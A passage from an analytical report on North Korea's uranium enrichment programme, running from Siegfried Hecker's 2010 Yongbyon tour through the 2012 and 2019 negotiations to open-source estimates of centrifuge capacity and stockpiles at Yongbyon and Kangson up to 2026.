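North Korea may also have wanted to win more concessions in a deal. In Foreign Affairs, Hecker called the display part of a "calculated plan", made around the time Barack Obama became president, to advance the nuclear programme and improve North Korea's diplomatic position. He thought it had in effect redefined denuclearisation. Pyongyang had seemed ready to trade away its plutonium complex, but it would almost certainly insist on keeping the centrifuges, which had a more believable civilian purpose.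 Pritchard had heard something similar a week before Hecker's tour. According to Crail, he described "a little bizarre reordering of priorities" in how officials spoke of the 2005 agreement, with more stress on a peace treaty, normal relations and compensation, and less said about giving up weapons.

Finneman and Pritchard gave more weight to North Korea's domestic politics. Their hosts wanted them to know that the transfer of power was going smoothly and that Kim Jong Un, the leader's son, had just become vice-chairman of the party's military commission. Finneman and Pritchard saw the reactor, the enrichment plant and the willingness to show it as signs that North Korea was going ahead with its plans for the 2012 centenary without waiting for Washington.

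### What North Korea did afterwards

North Korea may have had all of these motives at once, and nobody outside the leadership knows how its leaders weighed them. What the country did next gives some evidence of which mattered more.

Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin (2012) reported in *North Korea from 30,000 feet* that North Korea had so far refused their requests for a return visit and that, as far as they knew, no other foreigner had entered the plant. One tour was enough to prove that the plant existed, but a government that wanted to convince others of the plant's peaceful purpose would have had good reason to allow a second.

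The domestic motive for the tour itself looks secondary. According to Kyodo News' *IAEA concerned about new N. Korean nuclear facilities* (2010), North Korea's official media confirmed a working plant with "thousands" of centrifuges only in the week of 2 December. By then the foreign press had been writing about it for more than a week. If the leadership had staged the display mainly for North Koreans, it would probably not have waited so long to tell them about the plant.

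Later events weakened North Korea's explanation that the centrifuges were for making reactor fuel, but did not disprove it. On 2 April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart all its facilities at Yongbyon, including the enrichment plant, both to generate electricity and to strengthen its nuclear forces, openly admitting a military use. The light-water reactor was due in 2012, but the IAEA saw signs of it starting up only in late 2023, so for most of that time the centrifuges had no power reactor to supply. But Hecker had called the schedule unrealistic from the start, so the delay may reflect poor engineering more than a false explanation.

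There is better evidence that North Korea wanted to bargain, since it offered to discuss the plant within four months of the tour. Deterrence is hard to separate from bargaining, because other governments will concede more to stop a plant that worries them.

### Why a private scientist and not the IAEA

The IAEA's director general argued that the agency had "an essential role" in verifying North Korea's programme because it was the only multilateral organisation for that work. North Korea had several reasons to avoid its inspectors. They come with a legal mandate, and letting them in would have been hard to reconcile with Pyongyang's claim to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would also have asked for design information and a list of nuclear material, taken swabs and expected to return. In 1992 the agency's measurements had exposed problems in North Korea's plutonium declaration,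 and the dispute reached the Security Council the following year.

Hecker had to rely on what his hosts let him see in a few hours, and he needed an invitation to come back. Governments and other specialists still believed him, because a former director of Los Alamos could recognise a centrifuge hall and he had already served as a witness to the plutonium programme.

Private visitors were also a normal channel between the two countries. *Discussions with Ambassador Ri Gun* (2009), a set of notes from an earlier trip, records that in February 2009 the North Korean Foreign Ministry's director for American affairs greeted Hecker, Lewis, Carlin and three other Americans as the fourth American delegation that year. Stephen Bosworth had led one of the others as a private citizen, and he became the US special representative the same month. Such visitors could carry a message to the State Department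 without either government having to open negotiations.

After the tour in November 2010, the delegation met Ri Yong Ho. The biographical entry *Ri, Yong-ho* records that he had become a vice foreign minister that September. Hecker's articles attribute the political message to a "Foreign Ministry host", who may well have been Ri Yong Ho. The host said that North Korea still supported the 2005 joint statement. As a first step, he wanted Washington to reaffirm part of a joint communiqué from October 2000, in which each government had declared that it had no hostile intent towards the other. Hecker wrote that the officials he met had made it "abundantly clear" that they would not disarm without a fundamental change in relations with the United States.

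Hecker asked whether Pyongyang would consider a proposal of his own, the "three no's": no more bombs, no better bombs (which meant no more tests) and no exports, in return for an American effort to address North Korea's insecurity. The host replied, "If the U.S. government asks that question, I will answer it."

Critics of such visits can say that the team was carrying a message for Pyongyang, and Hecker more or less concedes this with his phrase "credible messengers". At Bosworth's press conference in Seoul, a journalist told him it seemed obvious that North Korea had used the visitors to send a message. The hosts chose the time and the room, and supplied the numbers and the civilian explanation. Hecker's trip report ends with a North Korean official's suggestion that the 2000 communiqué would be a good place to start.

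But Hecker also reported much that his hosts would not have wanted him to. He called the start date they gave "not credible", wrote that a hidden plant for HEU was likely, and urged other countries to shut down North Korea's smuggling. The United States also gave up very little through the visit, since private citizens could not make concessions on its behalf. If the team had refused to go, the plant would still have existed, and Washington would have had no eyewitness account of it. The case for accepting an invitation like this is strong as long as the visitors distinguish what they saw from what they were told, as Hecker mostly did.

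### How other governments reacted

In Seoul on 22 November, Bosworth denied that American policy had failed. He did not rule out talks but said he did not believe in "talking just for the sake of talking", and he declined to predict new sanctions. The next day, North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. From then on, governments dealt with the enrichment plant and the attack together.

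The American, South Korean and Japanese foreign ministers met in Washington on 6 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *ROK-U.S.-JAPAN JOINT STATEMENT AND PRESS CONFERENCE ON N.KOREA* (2010) contains their statements. The ministers condemned the plant as a violation of two Security Council resolutions and the 2005 joint statement. They said they would return to the Six-Party Talks only if North Korea made sincere efforts to improve relations with the South and took concrete steps towards disarmament. Hillary Clinton promised that "we will not reward North Korea for shattering the peace". South Korea's minister, Kim Sung-hwan, wanted China to give Pyongyang a clearer warning.

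China wanted to begin with talks. Its delegates told the IAEA board that the enrichment issue had caused "widespread concern" and proposed an emergency meeting of the six chief negotiators in Beijing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation on the DPRK Nuclear Issue* (2010). Clinton thanked Beijing but said the talks first needed "an appropriate basis". China was also slow to accept that the plant was real. A joint statement by Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao in January 2011 referred to North Korea's "claimed" enrichment programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the word as a concession to Beijing, whose foreign ministry had avoided acknowledging the plant days earlier.

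Russia objected to the enrichment, although Hecker had expected both Russia and China to defend it as North Korea's sovereign right. Russia's deputy nuclear envoy, Grigory Logvinov, told South Korean officials that the enrichment violated UN resolutions and the 2005 statement, according to a Yonhap story in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 2 December, 2010* (2010). The source was an unnamed South Korean official, so this is Russia's position as Seoul described it. The five governments therefore disagreed less about the plant than about whether to hold talks before North Korea had done anything to earn them.

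### Engagement or pressure

Hecker thought that waiting would make things worse. He ruled out a military attack and called tighter sanctions "a dead end", because the nuclear programme had advanced under them and Pyongyang looked more prosperous than before. He therefore favoured engagement. *North Korea in 2011* (Hecker and Carlin, 2012) argued that Washington should first try to prevent a third nuclear test and further missile launches, and leave full disarmament for later. Hecker and Carlin also worried that the tens of thousands of centrifuges needed to fuel North Korea's planned large power reactors could instead make several dozen bombs' worth of HEU a year.

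People who favoured pressure could also cite the hall in support of their position. North Korea had developed centrifuges while negotiating about disarmament and denying that it had them, so they had reason to doubt that a new promise would be more reliable, especially one about a site it had chosen to reveal. They could also argue that offering talks in direct response to the plant would have taught Pyongyang that it could get talks by violating its commitments.

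Hecker's argument against sanctions was weaker than his argument for talks. He believed that North Korea could not make many of the key parts and materials, and he wanted China to stop the trade in them. If he was right, at least one form of pressure could still limit the programme. His position makes most sense as a combination of strict export controls and early talks, which is closer to the American position than "dead end" suggests. The two sides differed mainly on whether North Korea had to stop enriching before the talks or as part of them.

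Pyongyang made the first move in March 2011, declaring during a visit by Russia's deputy foreign minister that it would return to the Six-Party Talks without preconditions and did not object to discussing enrichment there. It added that the talks could also settle a pause in nuclear and missile tests, and IAEA access to the centrifuges at Yongbyon, if each side acted at the same time. Hecker and Carlin considered this a somewhat positive signal, but thought the Western intervention in Libya had undercut it within days. Libya had given up its nuclear programme in 2003, and North Korea responded to the bombing by saying that a country could keep the peace only by building up its own strength.

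Washington and Seoul still wanted the enrichment to stop before full talks resumed. American and North Korean negotiators met in New York in July and in Geneva in October. Just before the Geneva meeting, Lewis, Hayes and Bruce (2011) wrote in *Kim Jong Il's Nuclear Diplomacy and the US Opening* that North Korea was giving high priority to its economy while increasingly hinting at another test in its statements. Kim Jong Il died that December, and Kim Jong Un succeeded him. The United States and North Korea had a deal by the following February.

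### The understanding of 29 February 2012

The deal is known as the Leap Day understanding. Glyn Davies, who had succeeded Bosworth, negotiated it in Beijing with Kim Kye Gwan, North Korea's first vice foreign minister. They produced no joint text, and the versions the two governments published on 29 February differed.

| Subject | American statement | North Korean statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests and long-range missile launches | Moratorium | Moratorium |
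| Yongbyon | Moratorium on "nuclear activities at Yongbyon, including uranium enrichment activities" | Moratorium on "uranium enrichment activity at Nyongbyon" |
| IAEA inspectors | Monitor the enrichment moratorium and confirm that the old reactor is disabled | Monitor the enrichment moratorium |
| Duration | No limit given | "While productive dialogues continue" |
| Food aid | 240,000 tonnes, with intensive monitoring | 240,000 tonnes, with the prospect of more |
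| Later talks | Steps to improve relations | Lifting sanctions and supplying light-water reactors to come first |
| Satellite launches | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Enrichment outside Yongbyon | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The United States also reaffirmed that it had no hostile intent towards North Korea, as the Foreign Ministry host had requested in November 2010. The deal was also fairly close to Hecker's formula. It would have stopped tests and enrichment at the one known plant, though it did not cover exports.

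Inspectors would have entered the hall for the first time and could have settled whether it was working. If the hall had stayed idle for a year, North Korea would have forgone up to about 40 kg of HEU, based on the hosts' figures. But it could have kept whatever uranium it had already enriched, and it did not have to declare any other plant. Davies himself had told the IAEA board in December 2010 that there was "a clear likelihood" of other enrichment facilities, in a statement that Arms Control Wonk (2010) quoted. The Americans therefore knew that the understanding, as a first step, probably left other plants to be dealt with later.

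The deal lasted less than seven weeks. On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite to mark the centenary of Kim Il Sung's birth, and on the same day it invited the IAEA to send inspectors. American officials said they had warned North Korean negotiators that a satellite launch would end the deal, because a satellite launcher uses the same technology as a long-range missile and resolution 1874 banned both. North Korea answered that a satellite was not a missile. The rocket broke up shortly after take-off on 13 April. Washington suspended the food aid and the Security Council condemned the launch. On 17 April North Korea declared that the deal no longer bound it, and the inspectors never went.

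It is unclear whether North Korea negotiated in bad faith. Evans Revere, a former State Department official, has said that North Koreans told him in December 2011, shortly before Kim Jong Il's death, that they planned to launch a satellite. If he is right, the launch was already planned, and neither government dealt with it in writing. In his 2023 book *Hinge Points*, Hecker argued that Washington should not have let the launch end its chance of getting inspectors into Yongbyon. The administration could reply that if it had ignored the first breach, North Korea would have had little reason to keep its other promises. The agreement collapsed over the launch, not over hidden centrifuges.

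### Hanoi

North Korea again offered concessions at Yongbyon in September 2018, when Kim Jong Un expressed willingness, in a joint declaration with South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, to dismantle the site's nuclear facilities permanently if the United States took "corresponding measures". By then outside analysts had publicly named Kangson as a suspected second enrichment site. In a speech at Stanford in January 2019, the American envoy, Stephen Biegun, said that Kim had also committed to dismantling plutonium and enrichment facilities beyond Yongbyon. The United States and North Korea therefore went to their summit in Hanoi the next month with different public accounts of what Kim had offered.

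The summit ended on 28 February without an agreement. Donald Trump told reporters the North Koreans had wanted sanctions lifted "in their entirety" and had offered to give up only part of what the United States wanted. When asked, he confirmed that he had raised a second enrichment plant, and said the North Koreans had seemed surprised by how much the Americans knew. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo added that even without Yongbyon, North Korea would still have had its missiles and warheads. In a television interview that May, Trump said Kim had five nuclear sites and had offered to give up one or two.

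Ri Yong Ho, by then foreign minister, said at a late-night press conference that North Korea had offered to permanently dismantle all plutonium and uranium production at Yongbyon, with American experts present. In exchange, he said, it wanted relief from five of eleven UN sanctions resolutions, and only from the parts that harmed the civilian economy. He added that the Americans had insisted on one more measure beyond Yongbyon.

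The two accounts of the sanctions are closer than they seem. The five resolutions, from 2016 and 2017, included the bans on coal, iron, seafood and textile exports that had cut off most of North Korea's trade. Lifting them would have been partial relief by number of resolutions but nearly complete relief by monetary value. The two governments also agreed that the United States had asked for something beyond Yongbyon, but they disagreed over whether Yongbyon alone was a fair exchange for what North Korea wanted.

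The offer was substantial because Yongbyon held the only known source of North Korean plutonium, as well as the enrichment plant that Hecker had seen. But the value of closing the enrichment plant depended on how much enrichment North Korea could do elsewhere, and the Americans now believed it could do a lot.

### Whether the hall narrowed the talks

The display arguably steered negotiations towards the site North Korea had chosen to reveal. North Korea's offers in 2011, 2012, 2018 and 2019 all named Yongbyon. Negotiators can write a freeze for a known building and send inspectors there. To cover a hidden plant, they have to reveal some of their intelligence or demand a full declaration, which North Korea resisted as a list of targets for an American attack.

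However, negotiations had focused on Yongbyon long before the hall existed. The 1994 freeze and the disabling work of 2007 centred on it because the reactor and the plutonium were there. The display also brought enrichment into the bargaining. In 2008 North Korea denied having any centrifuges, so it had no acknowledged enrichment to freeze. By 2012 it had agreed to stop enrichment at one plant and admit inspectors. This agenda was wider than that of the earlier talks, though it covered only part of the programme.

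The disclosure also did not lead American negotiators to forget about other sites, which they left out in 2012 to get a first step but raised in 2019. The hidden enrichment clearly mattered at Hanoi, because it made Yongbyon less valuable, but it may not have been decisive. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser and an opponent of such a deal, writes in his 2020 memoir that Trump asked Kim whether he would accept a percentage cut in sanctions instead of complete removal. If that is accurate, Trump might have settled for Yongbyon in exchange for less sanctions relief, and the talks failed mainly because Kim would not reduce his demands.

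## Enrichment plants found and shown since 2010

Hecker and others inferred from the 2010 hall that North Korea had another enrichment site, but they could not locate it. The second plant that Trump raised at Hanoi was that kind of site. Since then, satellites have photographed several large new buildings, and North Korea has published pictures of its centrifuges three times. No inspector has been inside any of the buildings.

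### The Yongbyon plant after 2010

A satellite image taken on 10 June 2013 shows a second centrifuge hall under construction next to the one Hecker had toured, before the roof hid its floor plan. In his 2021 history of the plant for 38 North, Heinonen describes the new hall as about the same size as the first, 120 metres by 15, with a main floor 93 metres long and two shorter sections. Assuming it used the same cascades that North Korean engineers described in 2010, he estimated that six would fit, bringing the whole plant to 4,000 centrifuges. He thought the second hall could have started enriching uranium in 2015.

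This hall tests the argument that North Korea was short of parts. The aluminium tubing it was known to have bought by 2011 would have made casings for only about 700 centrifuges beyond the first 2,000. If North Korea filled the second hall, it had another source of tubing or had learned to make its own, and it had a factory that could make about 2,000 more centrifuges within five years. The second hall is therefore better evidence for the factory than anything available in 2010, although it does not show where the factory was.

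North Korea added an annex between September 2021 and May 2022, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). While the work was still going on, Lewis (2021), in *Yongbyon Enrichment Plant*, written with Joshua Pollack and David Schmerler, estimated that it would raise the plant's output of weapons-grade uranium by up to 25%. That now looks low. Lewis and Lair (2025), in an analysis that Jeffrey Lewis wrote with his colleague Sam Lair, give the following figures for Yongbyon:

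| Part of the plant | Completed | Cascades | Centrifuges | HEU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hall (seen by Hecker) | 2010 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 kg |
| Second hall | 2013 | 16 | 2,624 | 49 kg |
| Annex | 2022 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 kg |

On these figures, the annex increased the number of machines by 43%. Part of the increase came from North Korea packing its newer halls more tightly than its older ones, which outsiders learned only from pictures of the interiors.

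The HEU column shows how much the halls could make if they produced HEU all year, but they have not always run. Heinonen notes that IAEA reports in 2021 described the plant as not enriching uranium at the time. By August 2024 the agency saw signs that both the plant and its annex were operating. It still called the site the "reported" enrichment facility because North Korea had never declared it.

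### Kangson

In 2018 researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California publicly identified a large building at Kangson, just south-west of Pyongyang, as a suspected enrichment plant.

Heinonen was not persuaded in his 2021 article, which responded to a joint report by RAND, an American research organisation, and South Korea's Asan Institute. The report assumed that North Korea had 8,000 centrifuges at Kangson, 10,000 at Bungang near Yongbyon and an unknown number at Sowi-ri. Heinonen cited a study which found that Kangson lacked the features of an enrichment plant of that size, and added that Hecker had doubts about it too.

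He also doubted that North Korea had the parts, because he saw few signs that it had obtained machine tools, fast-acting valves or maraging steel in large quantities. He concluded that the evidence supported no more than one pilot or demonstration plant outside Yongbyon, with perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges. He thought such a plant would more likely enrich LEU from Yongbyon further than repeat the whole process. Reasoning from a lack of known purchases had failed in 2010 and seems to have failed again, since Lewis and Lair now estimate that Kangson's main hall holds 3,936 centrifuges. RAND and Asan had assumed twice as many.

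In the late 1990s American officials suspected that North Korea had an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ni, but an inspection in 1999 did not confirm their suspicion. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, still cites that case as a reason not to call any North Korean building nuclear without an on-site inspection.

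On 26 August 2024, the IAEA reported that the Kangson complex "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and that North Korea had built an annex there between February and early April. It added that it could not confirm what any of these sites were for without access to them. North Korea published its first photographs of centrifuges on 13 September.

### Three sets of photographs

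North Korea had already told Kyodo News in August 2016 that it was producing highly enriched uranium for weapons and power, but it gave no quantities or locations. The photographs supplied much of the missing detail about the halls, but not where they were.

On 13 September 2024 state media published five pictures of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges with Hong Sung Mu, a leading nuclear scientist. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* counted six sections in the first room, each with four rows of about 70 machines, or about 1,680 machines. A second room, with a lower ceiling and a different floor, held hundreds more, some not yet connected. The two rooms together held more than 2,000, but the pictures do not show how many were working.

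38 North first guessed that the larger room was at Yongbyon, after comparing it with the 93-metre floor there. Lewis and Lair later assigned the pictures to Kangson, as did *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, a study by VERTIC, a British non-profit organisation that specialises in verification. According to Lewis and Lair, the hall at Kangson is also 93 metres long, which would explain 38 North's mistake, if it was one. The original halls at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that Khan ran, are the same length.

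State media published a second set of pictures on 29 January 2025, after Kim visited what they called a nuclear-material production base. Lewis and Lair place these pictures at the older Yongbyon plant, as does VERTIC. If they are right, the pictures gave the first public view inside that plant since Hecker's tour more than 14 years earlier.

The third set of photographs followed on 3 June 2026, and this time outsiders had already found the building. Beyond Parallel traced its construction, about 1.8 kilometres north of the older halls, from the first excavations in mid-December 2024. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told his board that it resembled Kangson in size and features. The new building measures about 120 by 48 metres, and Kangson's main building 115 by 52. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) found that commercial images supported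 this comparison. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken during construction, and on 8 June Grossi said the interior they showed was consistent with the new building.

| Published | Shown | Withheld | Where analysts place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Two rooms, more than 2,000 machines, some unconnected | Location, output, rotors | Kangson |
| January 2025 | Centrifuges in a working-size hall | Location, output, rotors | Older Yongbyon plant |
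| June 2026 | Cascades on two floors | Location, output, rotors, number of machines | New Yongbyon building |

North Korea let Hecker see the Yongbyon centrifuge hall in 2010 but did not allow photographs. From 2024 it published photographs of centrifuges without saying where they were taken. It also changed its account of what the centrifuges were for. Hecker's hosts had insisted that they were for making reactor fuel, but the September 2024 headline called the site a production base for "weapon-grade nuclear materials".

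The June 2026 report made the strongest claims. According to Davenport (2026) in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, it credited the new plant with "more sophisticated technologies" and quoted Kim as saying that capacity for weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Kim also announced that the leadership had updated the "digits that are critical for our nuclear activities". State media did not publish the digits, but Davenport takes them to mean a new target for warheads.

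Analysts found the new building within about six months of the first digging, which qualifies Hecker's warning that another plant would be hard to detect. They were already watching Yongbyon closely and knew what a North Korean enrichment hall looked like. They had neither advantage at Kangson, where about 15 years passed between the building's completion and its public identification.

### Whether Kangson was the earlier plant

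Lewis and Lair date Kangson's completion to 2003, seven years before Hecker's tour. If centrifuges were running there by then, North Korea would already have had a factory, trained crews and a tested design, which would largely explain how it equipped Building 4 in nineteen months.

Satellite images show that the Kangson building was under construction in 2002. That also makes the CIA's estimate that year, of a plant for two or more bombs a year, look more plausible. Lewis and Lair estimate the building's present capacity at 73 kg of HEU a year, enough for nearly three bombs at 25 kg each. Nobody has published evidence that the CIA had this building in mind, but critics who thought the agency had inferred a whole plant from some aluminium tubes may have been too harsh.

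The hall's floor is 93 metres long, like those at Kahuta and later at Yongbyon. This suggests that North Korea built the hall for cascades from the start, following a Pakistani plan. The builders could have reused a convenient factory design instead, but the match with Kahuta makes that less likely.

What nobody can date from a satellite image is the machines. The roof was on by about 2003, and the first public pictures of the inside are from 2024. North Korea could have filled the hall at any time in between, or in stages. Several things count against a full hall in 2003:

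- Heinonen's rule of thumb allows no demonstration plant before 2005.
- Kangson and the first Yongbyon hall together would have needed about 5,900 casings by 2010, and the Russian tubes were enough for 2,700.
- In late 2011 North Korea reportedly blamed inexperience for its start-up problems at Yongbyon, which would be odd if it had been running twice as many machines near Pyongyang for eight years.

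All of this would be consistent with Kangson having been a partly filled pilot plant before 2010 that was expanded later, or a building that stood half-empty for years because parts were late. How much of the plant was running affects estimates of the stockpile, because a plant running at full capacity from 2003, making 73 kg of HEU a year, would have produced about half a tonne by the time of Hecker's visit.

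The evidence from Kangson therefore confirms that North Korea built a second large enrichment plant, which it did not declare. It very probably started that building before the one at Yongbyon. It is reasonable to infer, but not confirmed, that North Korea enriched uranium at Kangson before November 2010. Hecker's early idea that North Korea had moved the Yongbyon centrifuges from another plant has gained no support, because Kangson has its own centrifuges. If the Yongbyon ones came from there, North Korea must have filled the Kangson hall twice. The original test site has not been found either. Heinonen wrote in 2021 that its location "remains unknown".

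Hecker's greatest worry had been a parallel plant of equal or greater capacity, set up to make highly enriched uranium. Kangson is about twice the size of the hall he saw, and North Korea says the plant makes weapons-grade material. But VERTIC finds that the cascades visible in the photographs look like known designs for making low-enriched uranium. North Korea could enrich that product to weapons grade in other cascades not shown in the photographs, or by feeding it back through the same ones.

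### Old machines or better ones

Analysts disagree about whether the centrifuges in the photographs are the type Hecker saw. 38 North judged in September 2024 that they were more advanced than the P-2 equivalents of 2010 and probably of North Korean design. It cited heavy footings, cooling coils that seemed to surround the motors inside the housings, and fast-acting valves and vibration sensors on individual machines. The valves close off a failing centrifuge so that dust and pressure waves do not wreck neighbouring machines.

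VERTIC, by contrast, found the machines' exteriors consistent with Hecker's description and with the dimensions of a G-2, the German model for the P-2, but did not rule out internal improvements. Lewis and Lair likewise treat the machines as P-2s and use the North Korean hosts' 2010 figure of 4 kg SWU a year for each.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Valves, sensors and footings make a plant safer and help it lose fewer machines, but they do not make a rotor spin faster. Hecker did not mention them in 2010, but he had only a few minutes to look down through windows. He reported seeing no cooling coils on the casings, though he would have missed them if they are inside the housings, as 38 North thinks. The comparison with 2010 is therefore weak evidence for a new design, and VERTIC's reading of the outsides is safer.

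The rotors determine how much uranium a plant can enrich, and North Korea has never shown one. VERTIC assumes that each machine produces 3.7 to 4.7 kg SWU a year. If the machines were P-2s that performed as well as the designs Glaser described, at 5 to 6 kg SWU a year, every estimate based on 4 would rise by 25 to 50 percent. The claim about "more sophisticated technologies" might refer to an improvement like that, or only to better controls.

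### How many machines make a cascade

Centrifuge estimates differ more widely for the plant shown in June 2026, although most analysts accept that it has 28 cascades. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) reports one expert's figure of about 4,600 centrifuges. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, a summary of a study that the network's own analyst co-wrote, gives VERTIC's count as 9,184. The first figure is 28 times 164, rounded, and the second is 28 times 328, so the whole gap comes from what each analyst counts as a cascade.

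The number of machines per cascade is also uncertain for the hall Hecker saw. His hosts told him it had six cascades, while Lewis and Lair count twelve. The total is the same either way, because six cascades of 328 machines and twelve of 164 both come to 1,968, close to the 2,000 the hosts claimed. In the new plant, analysts know the number of cascades but have to work out the number of machines, so their total doubles or halves depending on the cascade size they assume.

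| | 164 to a cascade | 328 to a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| First Yongbyon hall, 1,968 machines | 12 cascades | 6 cascades |
| New plant, 28 cascades | 4,592 machines | 9,184 machines |
| Floor area per machine in the new plant | about 1.0 m² | about 0.5 m² |
| HEU a year from the new plant | 85 kg (Lewis and Lair) | 160 kg (VERTIC) |

The hall's floor area gives a rough check on the number of centrifuges. Before any pictures of the inside appeared, Lewis and Lair measured the central hall at about 95 by 24 metres and assumed one floor of centrifuges. Their middle scenario had 28 cascades of 164, or 4,592 machines with half a square metre each. Photographs later showed two floors. If both are full-sized, 4,592 machines would have about a square metre each, more than in any earlier North Korean hall, where Lewis and Lair find 0.5 to 0.7. With 9,184 machines, each would have half a square metre.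 North Korea has been packing its halls more tightly over time, so the larger number fits that trend better, unless the upper floor is smaller than the lower one or North Korea has left room to expand.

What the hosts told Hecker also supports VERTIC's interpretation. If North Korean engineers call 328 machines a cascade, six cascades make up the 2010 hall. But the remark is old and came through an interpreter, and the engineers may have been counting pairs of smaller parallel cascades. The photographs don't easily settle the matter either, because a block of four long rows could be one large cascade or two small ones, depending on how the pipes connect them.

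38 North also quotes another expert's estimate that the new plant could make 100 to 200 kg of HEU a year. To make 200 kg with 4,600 centrifuges, each would have to do about 7 to 9 kg SWU a year, depending on the tails, which is more than any P-2 can do. The two experts probably assumed different numbers of machines.

### Capacity and stockpile

The first two sets of photographs changed VERTIC's estimate of North Korea's HEU. In 2023 it assessed that the country could have produced 0.28 to 2.1 tonnes by the end of that year. Its revised estimate is 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. Two more years of production explain most of the rise at the top of the range, since VERTIC put output before the new plant at about 215 kg a year. The bottom rose by one and a half tonnes, more than two years of production would add, because VERTIC had also raised its figure for centrifuge density in the newer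 halls and settled on one of its earlier sets of scenarios.

The narrower range reflects better knowledge of the plants' size. Analysts have learned less about how long and how well the plants have run, which photographs taken on a few days cannot show. VERTIC describes both ranges as what North Korea could have produced.

Other recent figures are similar. Grant Christopher of VERTIC put the stockpile at about 2,100 kg, according to Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet*. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, gave a figure of up to 2,000 kg in September 2025. The number of bombs depends heavily on the design. SpaceWar, reporting the minister's remarks, used 42 kg of HEU per weapon, while 38 North used 25 kg. Christopher's stockpile would make 50 bombs at 42 kg each, or 84 at 25 kg. Davenport cites a Federation of American Scientists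 estimate of about 60 warheads, including plutonium weapons.

VERTIC estimates that the new plant brings North Korea's total capacity to about 375 kg of HEU a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) equates this to 90,900 kg SWU a year, more than eleven times the capacity Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. Supplying that much would take about 21,600 centrifuges at 4.2 kg SWU a year each. Fuelling the light-water reactor, the stated reason for the first hall, would use only about 6% of this capacity.

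Kim claimed that capacity more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. According to Lewis and Lair's figures, the known halls had room for 8,528 centrifuges at the start of 2021, and the two annexes raised that to 12,464, an increase of 46%. The new Yongbyon plant brings the total to 17,056 with the smaller cascades, exactly double the 2021 figure, or 21,648 with the larger ones. So the claim holds only if Kim counted the new plant, which opened in 2026, if North Korea has improved its machines, or if it has plants that outsiders have not identified. The first explanation is the simplest, since he was standing in the new plant when he made the claim.

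Officials have claimed that there are further sites, but there is little public evidence of them. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), Chung said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment facilities every day. The new building at Yongbyon was not yet in use, so at least one of the four, and probably two, must have been outside Yongbyon and Kangson. In March 2026 he named Kusong as a third site. No photographs or matched satellite images have confirmed Kusong in the way they confirmed Kangson.

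### The IAEA's findings of 2026 and the latest extension

When Grossi visited Seoul in April 2026, he said he expected a "significant increase" in capacity from the new building, Euronews (2026) reported. He added that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without visiting the building.

The IAEA's annual report, dated 28 August 2026, was more definite about the building. The agency identified it as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility, with cascades on both floors and room for up to 28, according to *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The agency also saw signs that the annex at Kangson had begun operating in January, almost two years after the outside was finished, so a building that looks complete may not yet be a working plant.

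The agency was convinced of the plant's location and layout by the pictures, but it said nothing about the central question of output. Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) reported that the agency could not confirm how well the centrifuges performed, how much they ran, or how many were in each cascade. The agency did not say whether that number was 164 or 328.

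By mid-September, when the report came before the IAEA's General Conference, North Korea was building again, this time at the plant Hecker had visited. Zwirko (2026) reported the work on 29 September from commercial satellite images in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*. On 18 November Grossi told the IAEA board that the new extension had been "externally complete" by late October, about six weeks after construction began. He did not elaborate, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

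*Keeping up with the Kangs*, Lair's 2026 analysis with John Ford and Jeffrey Lewis, describes a small L-shaped addition. They think it is probably for more centrifuges, like the annex at Kangson, but its awkward position means it could have an operational or administrative use instead. Lair estimates that if the addition does hold centrifuges, about 2,000 of them could add 37 kg of HEU a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns*.

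On 24 November Albright's institute, ISIS, published its own analysis of the images, which The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex expansion may boost weapons-grade uranium production* (2026) covered the next day. ISIS found that the extension was mainly one large, undivided hall. It suggested that North Korea might have designed the hall specifically to make weapons-grade uranium, which would put the last stage of enrichment beside the centrifuges that Hecker's hosts said were for reactor fuel. ISIS also listed more LEU production, support for the existing halls, and research and development as possible uses.

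## What a disclosure chosen by the violator can and cannot establish

North Korea chose the building, the day and what to leave out, both for the 2010 tour and each time it published photographs of its centrifuges. Outsiders learned a lot about what North Korea has, but they could rule out very little.

### Displays, declarations and inspections

In a display, the owner of a site lets others look at it on the owner's terms. In a declaration, the owner commits to an account that can turn out false or incomplete. In an inspection, outsiders with a right of access check the site themselves.

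| | Display | Declaration | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Owner's choice | Every site the agreement covers | Inspectors' choice, within the agreement |
| Time | Owner's choice | Deadlines in the agreement | Inspectors' choice, sometimes without notice |
| Instruments | Visitors' eyes, and whatever the owner allows | None | Inspectors' own seals, cameras and samples |
| Follow-up | By invitation | Updates, which inspectors can check | Inspectors come back |

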